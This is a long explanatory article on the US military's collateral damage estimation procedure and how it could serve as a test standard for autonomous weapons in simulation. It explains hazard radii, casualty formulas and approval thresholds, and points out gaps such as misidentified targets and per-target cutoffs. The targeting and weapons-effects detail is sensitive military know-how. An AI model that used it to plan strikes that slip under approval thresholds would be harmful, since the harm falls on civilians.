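# The US military's collateral damage estimation procedure as a test standard for autonomous weapons

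## What is collateral damage estimation, and what would it mean to test a weapon against it?

Collateral damage estimation means predicting the harm a military strike will do to civilians and to anything else that is not its target. US forces follow a standard written method, the collateral damage estimation methodology, which the Joint Staff maintains as instruction CJCSI 3160.01. An analyst measures distances around the target, looks up hazard radii in tables and, if civilians remain at risk, estimates how many the strike will kill or injure. The result helps determine how senior the commander approving the strike must be.

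On April 17, 2025, a US air strike hit the port of Ras Isa in Yemen. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) reports in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) that the strike killed 80 civilians and injured 171. Those deaths are more than half of the 153 civilian deaths that the department attributes to its operations that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five questions that people preparing such a strike must answer. Have they positively identified the target, meaning they are reasonably certain that it is a legitimate military target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as toxic plumes within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or the same weapon used differently, spare them and still achieve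 the strike's objective? If not, how many civilian casualties will there be? Is that harm excessive for the military advantage expected, and must the decision go to a higher commander?

The fourth question can be hard to answer for a port. A port that serves both the enemy's forces and the civilian population is a dual-use target, and the analyst has to count the civilians inside its outline as civilian casualties, whatever the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how forces may attack).

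### The law behind the questions

The procedure is based on three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practicable, given the information reasonably available at the time.

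All three rules apply to what a commander could expect when making the decision. A commander who acted on good information and was unlucky may therefore have broken none of them, while one who ignored a warning about a school has probably broken at least one, even if the school turned out to be empty.

The procedure is mainly a way of taking precautions, and it also supplies a number to whoever has to judge proportionality. It is not itself law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as a means to help a commander adhere to the law of war, and add that it neither limits nor increases anyone's rights and obligations. A test of whether a weapon follows the procedure would therefore not show whether the weapon acts lawfully.

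### The editions, and the people who keep them

The instruction took its present shape in 2009. Before that, US forces used two 2007 documents, a manual on estimating damage and casualties from conventional weapons (August 31) and an instruction on no-strike policy (June 8). No-strike lists are registers of places and people that forces must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) canceled both documents, merged their contents and added standards for training analysts. Edition A replaced it in October 2012, and edition B replaced A on December 11, 2015. Edition B is easy to confuse with the canceled 2007 manual because both are numbered 3160.01B.

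The 2015 edition drew on lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and from the campaign against the Islamic State. Among other changes, the Joint Staff removed an analysis of minimum target size from the second level of the procedure. It also rewrote the first of the five questions, reasoning that positive identification is not primarily the analyst's responsibility.

Later editions C, D and E do not appear to be public in full. Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes edition C as classified and reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has used it. Edition D dates from May 2021. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition E dated July 31, 2024.

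The Joint Staff did not write the two older texts for the public either. It marked the 2009 edition "for official use only", and the American Civil Liberties Union now hosts a copy with page stamps from a records case about drones. The 2015 edition states that it is not approved for public release, but the Defense Department has since put it online.

An analyst today may therefore be following rules that differ from any version outsiders can read, so every detail needs the date of the edition it comes from. The basic structure seems to have survived, since the Joint Targeting School still teaches five levels of analysis in 2026, from "initial analysis" to "casualty analysis", under almost the same names as in the 2015 text. How much has changed within each level is not publicly known.

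Several bodies share the work. The Joint Staff's targeting division writes the policy. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, chartered under the armed services' logistics commands, produces the tables of hazard radii and accredits the tools for calculating them. It keeps the tables on a password-protected classified network, so even a reader with the full 2015 instruction lacks the numbers needed to apply it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplies population densities for the casualty estimate. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models chemical, biological and radiological plumes, and the Naval Oceanographic Office works out what happens downstream if a strike breaks a dam. Regional commanders keep the no-strike lists and decide how their own forces must identify a target.

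In 2009 the Joint Targeting School was the only school accredited to teach the procedure. Its 2026 syllabus lists eleven accredited schools, including ones in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and one run for NATO in Britain. The students are people assigned to jobs that involve making estimates. The course lasts five days and ends with a practical and a written exam. Students must score at least 80 percent on each, and anyone who fails either one must repeat the whole course before trying again.

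When a target may soon be gone, an air controller on the ground, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a quick "field" estimate, usually by voice, even if they are not certified analysts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the fire.

### A formal core between two judgments

The procedure seems to resemble a formal specification, partly because a school can mark an estimate right or wrong. The syllabus says students will learn to produce "correct" evaluations at each level, and the practical paper gives them 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet or 105 with a calculator. The instruction describes the method as simple and repeatable, and sets it out in numbered steps through five levels, each of which ends in a result of Low or High. A Low result supports the engagement under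 stated restrictions. A High result means the strike needs further analysis or, at the last level, higher approval. Some of the rules are precise enough to program easily. For instance, the imagery behind the estimate should be no more than 90 days old before a strike, or 180 if a commander waives the limit because nothing seems to have changed in the area.

The instruction also calls the procedure a balance of probability, statistical analysis and "operational art", and warns analysts and commanders against taking its values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The values come from weapons tests, observations in combat and computer models, all of which vary. They also depend on the analyst's choices, so two competent analysts could follow the instruction faithfully and get different numbers. If the building nearest the target is solid and the one behind it is flimsy, for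 example, the analyst may work from the weakest structure, which gives a more cautious answer, or treat each structure separately, which takes longer but tends to give a finer casualty estimate. The instruction leaves this choice to the analyst, who must then be consistent and tell the commander what assumptions went into the result.

The estimate does not bind the commander, because military objectives, risk to friendly forces and other factors may outweigh it. It should not be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target, and it does not restrict self-defense. The 2015 edition exempts direct-fire weapons such as tank cannon, machine guns and aircraft guns up to 105 millimeters, because the danger from them depends more on where the rounds land than on the explosion. A robot armed with a machine gun would therefore not need an estimate.

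The procedure has a formal measuring stage between two human judgments. Before the measuring starts, someone must have identified the target and confirmed that it is valid; otherwise, the analyst stops. After the measuring ends, someone must decide whether the expected harm is excessive. A tester can hope to find machine-checkable rules in the measuring stage.

### What an autonomous weapon changes

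An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This paraphrases the definition in the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A guided bomb that steers itself to coordinates chosen by an analyst is not autonomous in this sense, because a person selected the target.

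The US military generally treats weapons fired by drones identically to weapons fired by other aircraft, according to a Defense Department lawyer's letter attached to Manes (2010), a declaration for a lawsuit over records on drone killings. This makes sense if the procedure is about the warhead and its surroundings, since moving the pilot out of the cockpit changes neither. A person also still chooses the target and can ask for an estimate first. An autonomous weapon, however, may encounter its target only after people have made their last decision. Either the weapon must then apply the procedure itself, or people must have applied it in advance to every target the weapon might choose.

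### Testing by falsification

Releasing an autonomous weapon among civilians to see how it behaves would be irresponsible, so much of the testing would have to happen in simulation. One method is falsification, in which the tester writes down a requirement that every run must meet and then searches for a simulated run that violates it.

The 2015 edition's rule for moving targets translates easily into a test requirement. The result is Low if the target is at least the tabulated radius from the nearest collateral object (a civilian or protected person, building or thing that is not the target) when the weapon detonates, and High if it is closer. Suppose the weapon is a missile, the target is a moving truck, and the radius is 60 meters, an invented figure. The requirement is then that the truck is at least 60 meters from every collateral object at detonation.

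At launch, the truck is 210 meters short of a roadside school and heading toward it at 15 meters per second. The missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. In that time the truck travels 300 meters, so the missile hits it 90 meters beyond the school, and the requirement is met with 30 meters to spare. The tester reads all this from the trace, the time-stamped record of the run.

A search program then varies conditions that the weapon does not control, such as the wind and the moment when the driver brakes. In a later run, the truck slows for a bend and covers only 250 meters in the same 20 seconds. The missile hits it 40 meters beyond the school, 20 meters too close. This trace is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the simulated weapon can break the requirement. The search may be random or directed, as in adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely paths to a failure.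 If the search finds no counterexample, the tester learns less, because the search may not have tried a run that would fail.

Each trace needs a test oracle, the usual software engineering term for a program or person that decides whether the requirement held. In the example, the oracle only has to do one subtraction, but the result depends on the list of collateral objects, so every run passes if the school is missing from that list.

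### Why a direct hit can be a failure

Engineers who test driverless cars or aircraft in simulation can often count a collision as a failure and use the distance at closest approach to measure how near a run came to one. A missile is meant to hit something, so the natural substitute is miss distance, the gap between the point of impact and the point of aim. It measures accuracy well.

Miss distance is nearly useless as a measure of wrongful strikes. It is zero when a missile hits an ambulance dead center, and also when it hits a correctly identified ammunition truck parked against the wall of a crowded clinic. A missile that goes astray and lands in an empty field scores far worse, even though it hurts nobody.

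The ambulance is the more worrying case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote to the 2015 edition that, based on operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how reliable the claim is. If it is even roughly right, most of the strikes that a test ought to catch would score well on one that rewards accuracy.

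The 80 deaths at Ras Isa also do not show by themselves whether the planners followed the procedure. A commander with enough authority may approve a strike that he expects to kill civilians, and proportionality depends on what he expected. To rule on a simulated strike, a judge would need a trace that records what the weapon identified the target as, what the target actually was, who was inside the hazard radius, what information was available before launch, and whether someone with the authority to accept the expected harm had done so.

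## Where do the effects radii come from, and what do they promise?

At the first four levels, a Low or High result usually depends on the same comparison as the rule for moving targets. The analyst measures the distance from the aimpoint or the edge of the target to the nearest collateral object and compares it with the collateral effects radius. This radius is the tabulated distance from a detonation beyond which the risk to collateral objects falls below a set threshold.

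A High result usually sends the analyst on to the next level, where the analysis is more specific. In the 2015 edition, a single Level 1 radius covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory, and a Low at Level 2 allows only guided weapons. At Level 3 the radius depends on the particular weapon and, for some warheads, on whether the explosion is buried. Level 4 also takes into account how well the neighboring buildings withstand blast, and Level 5 is the casualty estimate.

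What a Low result means for a person standing just outside the radius depends on how the munitions-effectiveness group determined that radius. The tables of radii are classified, so the distances in the worked examples below are invented.

### Two distances in one number

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in the 2015 edition that a radius includes the reach of the warhead's dominant hazard and an allowance for error. The dominant hazard is usually flying fragments when a bomb bursts on the surface, but when it penetrates the ground or a building before exploding, the hazard is earth thrown from the crater or debris from the building. Cluster munitions need a further allowance for bomblet scatter, for which the group uses the worst case.

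The allowance for error has two parts. Delivery error is how far the weapon tends to land from its aimpoint, stated as the radius of a circle in which planners expect 90 percent of the munitions to land. Target location error is how far the target's recorded coordinates, including height, may be from its true position, stated as the distance within which the true position lies 90 percent of the time. The combined figure, total error 90, is the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares.

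Suppose the delivery error is 6 meters and the target location error is 8 meters. Their squares, 36 and 64, add up to 100, so the total error is the square root of 100, or 10 meters. This is less than the 14 meters from simple addition because the two errors are rarely both large and in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each follows the usual bell curve in every direction, the total is a 90 percent distance, like the two inputs.

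Suppose a standing person's risk of a serious wound has fallen to 10 percent at 28 meters from the explosion. Adding the 10 meters of error gives a radius of 38 meters. The group rounds its table values up to keep them cautious and simple to use, so the entry might be 40 meters.

Adding the 28 and the 10 is an assumption, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff say only that the tables "combine" the effects distance with the total error. If the group used a root-sum-square here too, the radius would be just under 30 meters. The 2015 edition lists a 2008 publication on developing the tables among its supporting documents, which presumably explains how the two are combined.

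Both error terms cover only errors in location, so neither accounts for a misidentified target, such as the ambulance hit dead center. The tables also use the total error for a fixed target, even when the target is moving. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that a weapon is not significantly less accurate when it follows a moving vehicle, and they ask planners to allow separately for the vehicle's speed and maneuvers. So in the earlier example of the truck and the school, the 60-meter radius would not account for the driver braking.

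### What the thresholds allow

At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a probability below 10 percent that fragments or another primary damage mechanism will seriously wound a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open rolling terrain. The 2015 glossary defines a serious injury as incapacitation that requires treatment at a medical facility. The threshold sets no separate limit for deaths.

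The 10 percent limit applies to each person, so the risk that someone in a group is seriously wounded can be much higher. If 20 people are waiting for a bus just outside the radius, each with an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one is seriously wounded is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20), and on average two would be. The result would still be Low if there were no other collateral objects or special hazards nearby, and a Low result at these levels requires no casualty estimate.

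The people at the bus stop would share one explosion, so their risks would not be independent. If the bomb lands short, they are all in more danger at once. In the extreme case, either all of them are hurt or none are, with a 10 percent chance that all are and a 90 percent chance that none are. The expected number of casualties is two with or without this dependence, so a tester can ignore it when estimating that number, but not when estimating the chance of any casualty.

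US forces use a much stricter figure for their own troops. *A Methodology to Assess Lethality and Collateral Damage for Nonfragmenting Precision-Guided Weapons* (Humphrey, See and Faulkner, 2008) gives both definitions as applied to a new bomb. The collateral effects radius is the distance at which a standing person has at most a 10 percent chance of a serious or lethal wound. The risk estimate distance, which planners use for friendly forces, is the distance at which a person has at most a 0.1 percent chance of injury, including lesser injuries. Neither distance by itself forbids a strike. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude live-fire training from the collateral damage procedure, saying that it allows more risk than is acceptable in training.

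Level 4 has a threshold for buildings instead of people. In the overview of the 2015 edition, the threshold is less than 1 percent fractional structural damage from the warhead's blast, but in the Level 4 appendix and the summary of the tables, it is a less than 1 percent *probability* of fractional structural damage. The overview's wording seems to limit how much of the building the blast damages, while the other limits how often damage occurs without specifying how much damage counts.

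This difference in wording can change a test's result. Suppose a simulated bomb destroys 3 percent of a clinic's structure in one run out of 200 and leaves it untouched in the rest. The damaging run violates the overview's threshold, but the weapon passes under the other wording because damage occurred in only 0.5 percent of the runs. A tester would need the Joint Staff to clarify which meaning it intended.

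Level 4 uses damage to a building as a proxy for injury to the people inside it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that injury remains the primary concern at this level, and they assume that blunt trauma from collapse and secondary debris accounts for most indoor injuries. They also require most weapons at this level to explode inside the target building or underground, so that the walls or the earth absorb the fragments. If the assumption holds and the fragments are absorbed, a building that suffers almost no structural damage should protect its occupants fairly well. Structural damage is a poor guide to the risk to a person in the street outside, and the analyst has to assess known outdoor gathering places separately, using the Level 3 radius.

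Level 4 radii also depend on how well the neighboring buildings withstand blast, so the analyst has to identify each type of structure. When that is impossible, the table provides an average value for an "unknown" structure. This is less cautious than using the worst case, because a building weaker than average could suffer more damage than the threshold allows even outside the radius. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the tables include assumptions designed to lower this risk, and they tell analysts to look for the most reasonable match before choosing "unknown".

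### How much slack is there at the edge?

For guided weapons, the real risk at the edge of the radius is probably well below 10 percent. One small reason is rounding up, which adds 2 meters in the example. Another is that the group uses the error of the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. If the bomb on the aircraft has a better guidance kit, with a delivery error of 3 meters instead of 6, the total error falls to about 8.5 meters and the radius could be 36.5 meters. An analyst who applies the table's 40 meters then has an extra margin of 3.5 meters.

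Most of the slack in the example comes from adding the error to the effects distance. A person standing 40 meters from the aimpoint faces a 10 percent risk only if the bomb lands about 12 meters closer to them than intended. With a total error of 10 meters and the bell curve assumed above, that happens in fewer than one drop in 200. In the other drops the person's risk is below 10 percent, but outsiders can't calculate how far below because they don't have the curves showing how quickly the danger falls with distance.

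If the group instead combines the distances by root-sum-square, the radius is 30 meters. A person at its edge would be within 28 meters of the explosion in about 30 percent of drops, and the average risk would probably be not far below 10 percent. To work out how much danger a Low result permits, a tester therefore needs the combining rule as well as the threshold.

The table entries for unguided bombs are less cautious because they use the mean error for each type of delivery aircraft. A worse-than-average delivery can easily exceed that allowance. For artillery, the error depends on whether an observer corrects the fire and whether the target is beyond half the gun's maximum range.

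A circle is also a simplification. Weapons tests have shown that most of the lethal effects travel into the half of the area ahead of the burst, in the direction the weapon was flying. The radius represents the largest hazard distance, so someone behind the burst probably faces less risk than someone equally far in front of it. At Level 1 the radius can overstate the hazard even more, because a single radius has to cover nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory, and most of them are presumably less dangerous than the one used to set it.

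These reasons for comfort apply only if the weapon works as designed, since the tables make no allowance for malfunctions.

### Mannequins, pigs and a 10 percent risk

Testers cannot measure the risk of a serious wound directly, because they cannot put people near the bomb. Humphrey and colleagues show how one team tried to work around this problem. The team's weapon, the Focused Lethality Munition, has a carbon-fiber case that breaks into small fibers instead of steel fragments, and a tungsten filling that strengthens the blast close to the bomb. Its purpose was to let aircraft attack targets near civilians.

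The team collected data from five static detonation events at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and 11 live F-15E flights at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They surrounded the targets with full-weight mannequins, "gel men", wooden dummies and cylinders fitted with pressure sensors. After each event they photographed the site, measured how far each mannequin had moved and recorded burns, punctures and missing limbs.

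They then had to decide what would have happened to a living person. They judged injuries from the force of the blast by how far it threw each mannequin. A mannequin thrown 10 feet or more counted as dead or dying, and one thrown between 5 and 10 feet as severely hurt. Burns were harder to judge because mannequins have no skin, so the team looked at commercially butchered pigs during the early tests. A physician judged the depth of a burn by how thickly tungsten covered the skin.

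The final scores covered two of the four ways in which the bomb could hurt someone. The team had planned to estimate a third, lung damage, from the pressure sensors, but the data were corrupted. They documented the fourth, secondary debris (pieces of the weapon or of nearby objects), but did not score it because it was too unpredictable to repeat.

Contractors made this assessment for an unusual warhead, and the munitions-effectiveness group may have better methods for ordinary bombs, whose fragments are easier to count. But the probability of a serious wound depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. Humphrey and colleagues used "serious/lethal" to mean an injury bad enough to kill within four hours without competent medical help. The 2015 glossary's definition requires only incapacitation that needs treatment at a medical facility. Under the stricter four-hour definition, the 10 percent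 line would lie closer to the bomb, so the same description would fit a shorter radius.

Live tests also need many mannequins to show that a risk is low. Suppose testers place 20 at one distance and none suffers a serious wound. If the true risk were 10 percent, they would still see this result about 12 percent of the time. They would need 29 mannequins without a serious wound to bring that chance below 5 percent, and the result would cover only one warhead, at one distance, with one fuze setting. Testing every entry in the tables this way would be enormously expensive, so it makes sense to run fewer live tests and use them to check computer models.

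### From test site to table

The munitions-effectiveness group sponsors a program of this kind, called Enhanced Weaponeering and Collateral Damage Estimation. The Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, in Virginia, leads the tests and the modeling, and Army engineers and the Army's Aberdeen Test Center take part. NSWCDD (2021) reported in May that the program had carried out eight munitions tests since July 2020. In one, a 500-pound bomb exploded in the soil beneath a 2,500-square-foot concrete-block building.

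The engineers vary the munition, the soil and other test conditions, and measure the blast and the debris that a buried weapon throws out. They use the measurements to improve detailed simulations, which run on a computer cluster and extend the data to untested cases. They then use the simulations to revise the simpler models that planners use for quick answers in the field.

Michael Gallamore, the program's technical lead, told the center's press office that the field models were "very conservative" and almost ruled out some missions that could probably go ahead. He said the tests had confirmed this. His view deserves some weight because his team had seen the data, but the article gives no figures. The program also exists partly to remove excess caution, which is another reason to see the results before relying on them. He may well be right about the hazards the models include, but they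 may omit others.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), covers the program in its annual reports. Its fiscal 2022 edition of *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* describes "several" tests of buried munitions and of explosions inside buildings. The testers built a many-sided structure near one of the buried weapons to learn how ground shock and flying debris would affect a neighboring building.

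In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported a kinetic impact test at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and a follow-on test with buried ordnance at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. Together they let engineers study a weapon's impact and its underground explosion as a single event. At Aberdeen the program also tested the debris from a two-story building. The work continued, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the newest available, describes "multiple" tests of deeply buried munitions and building debris. According to DOT&E, the program has used its data to develop and check methods for predicting the mass, speed and distribution of building fragments, as well as craters, thrown soil, ground shock and blast pressure.

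The test office says that the group reduced the error margins in the radii tables by updating them with new data in fiscal 2022, and reduced them again with further updates the next year. In 2022 the group also added radii for weapons with proximity fuzes, which go off near the target, and point-detonation fuzes, which go off on contact. The office does not explain "error margins", which may mean the allowance for error inside each radius or the uncertainty in the tabulated number.

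Either way, some radii have probably become shorter. This would be good engineering if the old ones were longer than necessary, but it would also mean that a civilian just outside a new radius is in more danger than one just outside the old radius, even though both strikes are rated Low under the same 10 percent threshold. Anyone comparing simulated strikes across several years should record which tables each test used.

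### Debris, ground and soil

In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that nobody had characterized the effects of blast-induced debris, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard to noncombatants. They say this in the paragraph that sets the Level 4 threshold, where debris matters most because the threshold concerns structural damage from blast. A wall that keeps standing can still shed pieces into a room, and pieces of the target building can fly into the street.

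In 2008, Humphrey and colleagues had found no reliable way to predict secondary debris in all settings. Tests since then have plainly narrowed that gap in knowledge. It is less clear whether the current radii include everything learned in the program, because the test office describes the work only in general terms.

The tables also assume rolling terrain and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the true radius can be significantly larger than the published one in flat, open terrain, presumably because fewer folds in the ground stop the fragments. They offer no correction factor. Desert, jungle and hard soil may also change a weapon's effects, and commanders should consider such conditions along with the analysis.

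This is a problem for simulation in particular. If a simulated weapon attacked a vehicle on a flat plain, 45 meters from a group of herders, and the table gave a radius of 40 meters, the test would record a Low result. If the true radius on that ground were 50 meters, the herders would face more than the permitted risk, and the program could not detect this unless someone had built the terrain into the rule. This omission may be considerable for many deserts, where US forces have done much of their recent fighting.

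Researchers are also still trying to measure brain injury. The test community, working with the University of Virginia, has developed an initial model of the risk from a single large blast and delivered a first version of the software, with checks planned for fiscal 2026. DOT&E presents this as part of the collateral damage work, but the use it names is for friendly troops close to a strike. It is unclear whether the civilian radii will also account for brain injury.

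The radii also exclude secondary explosions, such as those of stored weapons or fuel, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider them impossible to measure or predict consistently. For the ammunition truck beside the clinic, the radius would account for the missile's warhead but not the ammunition in the truck.

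## How are expected casualties counted, and who may approve the strike?

If a clinic is still inside the Level 4 radius after the analyst has tried every reasonable weapon, fuze and aimpoint, the strike goes to Level 5, where the analyst estimates how many civilians it would kill or injure. The commander uses that estimate to determine whether he has the authority to approve the strike.

Some strikes need a Level 5 casualty estimate for other reasons. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require one whenever the target is dual-use or the enemy may have forced or lured civilians there as human shields. They also require one if the strike could cause a toxic plume or an environmental hazard that planners cannot mitigate, or if there is an outdoor gathering place inside the Level 3 radius. Strikes using some bombs whose fuzes cannot delay the explosion until the warhead is buried also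 need an estimate, because mitigation for those bombs stops at Level 3.

A strike that reaches Level 5 keeps that label, and a Low result there can include expected casualties. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a Joint Staff briefing dated November 10, 2009, has a chart that marks casualties "no" for Levels 1 to 4 and "yes" for Level 5. The "no" is too strong, since a person at the edge of a Level 3 radius may face a risk of a serious wound of almost 10 percent. The "yes" is sometimes too strong as well, because if the only thing planners cannot protect is a civilian power line, the 2015 result is Level 5 Low with no expected casualties.

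### The formula

For each building or outdoor area inside the radius, the analyst fills in one line of a worksheet and calculates:

**casualties = (floor area ÷ 1,000) × share affected × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

Floor area is length times width times the number of floors, in square feet. The hazard area is everything within the radius of the aimpoint or of the target's outline. The share affected is the part of the building inside that area, which the analyst estimates by eye and rounds to a multiple of 5 percent. The analyst excludes buildings that stand behind something solid enough to shield them. The analyst then adds up the lines, adds any human shields and any casualties that other agencies predict from plumes, floods or contaminated water, and rounds the total up to a whole number.

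In one step of the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the analyst to record only the part of the building inside the hazard area, and the formula then multiplies that area by the share affected. Anyone who followed both steps literally would reduce the building's area twice. The notes under the worksheet and the 2015 steps both start from the whole building, which is presumably what the Joint Staff meant. An experienced analyst would probably notice the problem, but a programmer who coded the 2009 steps as written might not.

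### Where the population densities come from

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table of 26 kinds of place, including "museum", "heat processing" and three classes of single-family home. Each has a value for day, for night and for "episodic events" such as religious holidays. The table's cells are empty in the public editions because the values differ by country.

In 2009 the regional commands were responsible for compiling the values, with help from the intelligence agencies. By 2015 Oak Ridge National Laboratory was producing the tables with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with maps and imagery. The commands remained responsible for the tables in their regions and told Oak Ridge which ones they needed first. A command may use several tables for one country if parts of the country differ enough.

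The day and night values describe what is culturally normal for each kind of place. Commands can decide when "day" begins, but by default it runs from the start of morning nautical twilight to the end of evening nautical twilight, which includes some time when the sun is below the horizon. If the forces have watched a building long enough to know its pattern of life, meaning who comes and goes and when, the analyst should use that information instead of the table. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that this refined estimate is valid only while the forces keep the target identified and the pattern-of-life data current.

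When nobody knows how many people use a tent, the analyst by default assumes it has the same population density as a poor rural family house. For a cemetery, the analyst should look for a pattern of life in each case and document it if the estimate is zero.

The estimate leaves out passers-by, such as drivers on a road or people walking down a street, unless planners have precise data about them. The 2015 edition also treats people using a canal as transient, although commanders may use their own knowledge to set a density for them. The total is therefore closer to an estimate for known places than for everyone near the explosion, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting it as a precise "casualty count".

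### How one foot can turn one casualty into four

The casualty factor is the fraction of people in a place who are likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. Under the 2009 rules, outdoor places and dual-use targets always get 1.0. For any other building, the analyst divides the radius in half. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half. The reasoning is that walls partly protect the people inside, at least when the building is not too close.

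Suppose the target is near a two-story house with 2,400 square feet of floor area, and the table gives 3 people per 1,000 square feet. If half of the house is inside the hazard area, the affected 1,200 square feet hold about 3.6 people. The analyst multiplies this number by the factor and rounds up, so a factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of 1 casualty (0.9 before rounding) and a factor of 1.0 gives 4.

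Moving the aimpoint by one foot can change the casualty estimate. In this example, the house is 40 feet long and 30 feet wide, its short end faces the aimpoint, and the Level 4 radius is 40 feet, an invented figure. If the near wall is 20.5 feet from the aimpoint, the hazard area covers 19.5 feet of the house's length, or about 49 percent, which the analyst records as 50 percent. No part of the house is in the inner half of the radius, and the estimate is 1. If the aimpoint is one foot closer, the hazard area covers 20.5 feet, or about 51 percent, and the analyst still records 50 percent. But the near wall is now within 20 feet of the aimpoint, in the inner half of the radius, so the factor for the whole affected area becomes 1.0 and the estimate is 4.

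The estimate jumps far more than the danger to the family does, because the rule treats the part of the house 39 feet away as if it were as dangerous as the part 19.5 feet away. The multiplication is simple, and two analysts with the same inputs would always get the same answer. But if their measurements of the same photograph differed by a foot, one could report four times as many casualties as the other.

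The casualty estimate jumps even more sharply at the edge of the radius when people are outdoors. In the earlier example, the 20 people at the bus stop were just outside the radius, so no casualty estimate included them. If the stop were just inside the Level 3 radius and the analyst knew that people gather there, all 20 would count as casualties, although the expected number of serious wounds would still be about two. The procedure can therefore overestimate harm just inside the radius and omit harm just outside it, and these errors cancel only if people happen to be spread out in a way that balances them.

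### What changed in the 2015 factors

The results for the house are the same under the 2015 rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now print separate factor tables for guided weapons, unguided bombs and artillery, but they kept the two values and the inner-half rule. They also added a rule for certain guided warheads that appear in the Level 4 table but cannot bury themselves completely. For those, the analyst applies the Level 4 radius to nearby buildings.

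The larger change is in how analysts count people inside dual-use targets. The 2009 rules required the analyst to count everyone expected to be inside a dual-use building as a civilian casualty, even if the hazard area covered only a small part of it. If intelligence analysts had estimated how many people were inside, that number became the casualty estimate. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst counts only the people in the part of the building within the Level 3 radius for an unburied explosion, still with a factor of 1.0. The Joint Chiefs of Staff chose that radius because they do not assume that a target's own walls will protect the people inside from fragments.

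The two rules usually give the same estimate for a small building, because the whole building is inside the radius, but they can differ widely for a large one. Consider a hypothetical fuel depot with 20,000 square feet of floor area and 2 workers per 1,000 square feet, a quarter of it within the radius. For the same bomb and aimpoint, the 2009 estimate is 40 and the 2015 estimate is 10. The 2015 estimate is probably closer to the truth if the weapon works and the fuel does not catch fire. But the procedure does not cover secondary explosions, which may be the main danger to the other 30 workers.

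The change also limits the rule for dual-use ports described earlier, because under the 2015 worksheet the estimate includes only civilians within the radius.

The estimate counts human shields individually, without applying any factor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat people who chose to be shields as taking part in the fighting and leave them out. They count shields whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, as well as those whose status is unknown, because an analyst who can't tell must assume the person is protected. The 2009 worksheet added to the total known shields who were there against their will or whose status was unknown. The 2015 edition also includes "unwitting" shields, but lets the analyst leave out those whom a change of weapon, fuze or aimpoint would spare.

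### Low at night, High by day

The analyst estimates three civilian casualty totals, for day, night and any special event, and compares each with the casualty cutoff value. The rules of engagement set this value, and a strike whose estimate exceeds it needs higher approval. If all the totals exceed the cutoff, the result is High. If only some do, the 2015 edition specifies that the result is Low, with a restriction on the strike's timing.

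Suppose a strike would affect 2,000 square feet of a school, with 15 people per 1,000 square feet by day and nobody at night. At a factor of 1.0, the estimate is 30 casualties by day and 0 at night. With a cutoff value of 5, the result is Level 5 Low, "night attack only". If the school holds evening events, the analyst may have to add that the attack must not happen during one.

Compliance with a time restriction like this is easy to check afterward from the strike's time, date and coordinates, but the population density estimate behind it is harder to check. Families who have fled the fighting may be sleeping in the school, which would make night the worst time to bomb it. The instruction lets commands correct the table from current intelligence, so a good analyst with good surveillance would catch this, but an analyst who relied on the table would miss the families.

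The analyst always rounds the total up, so even an estimate of 0.05 becomes 1 and exceeds a cutoff value of zero. In the house example, both positions of the aimpoint would give a High result with that cutoff. With a cutoff value of 3, the one-foot shift would move the strike from Low to High.

### A line of authority

In both public editions, a strike with a High result needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless an order has delegated that authority to someone lower down. The cutoff value therefore never forbade a strike. Adams (2017), in a legal article on the method, describes the cutoff as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties per target that a decision maker can approve on their own authority.

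The cutoff applies "for each target". If it is 3, a single strike with an estimate of 4 would need higher approval, but ten strikes with an estimate of 3 each would not need it on that ground, even though they add up to 30 expected casualties.

A High result at Level 5 also makes the target "sensitive", which sends it to Sensitive Target Approval and Review, a procedure with its own instruction, CJCSI 3122.06. Regional commanders use this procedure to present the case to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also count a target as sensitive if striking it could have political consequences, would have effects across a national border, or might flood land by breaking a raised canal. A strike with an estimate of zero casualties can therefore still need the Secretary's approval.

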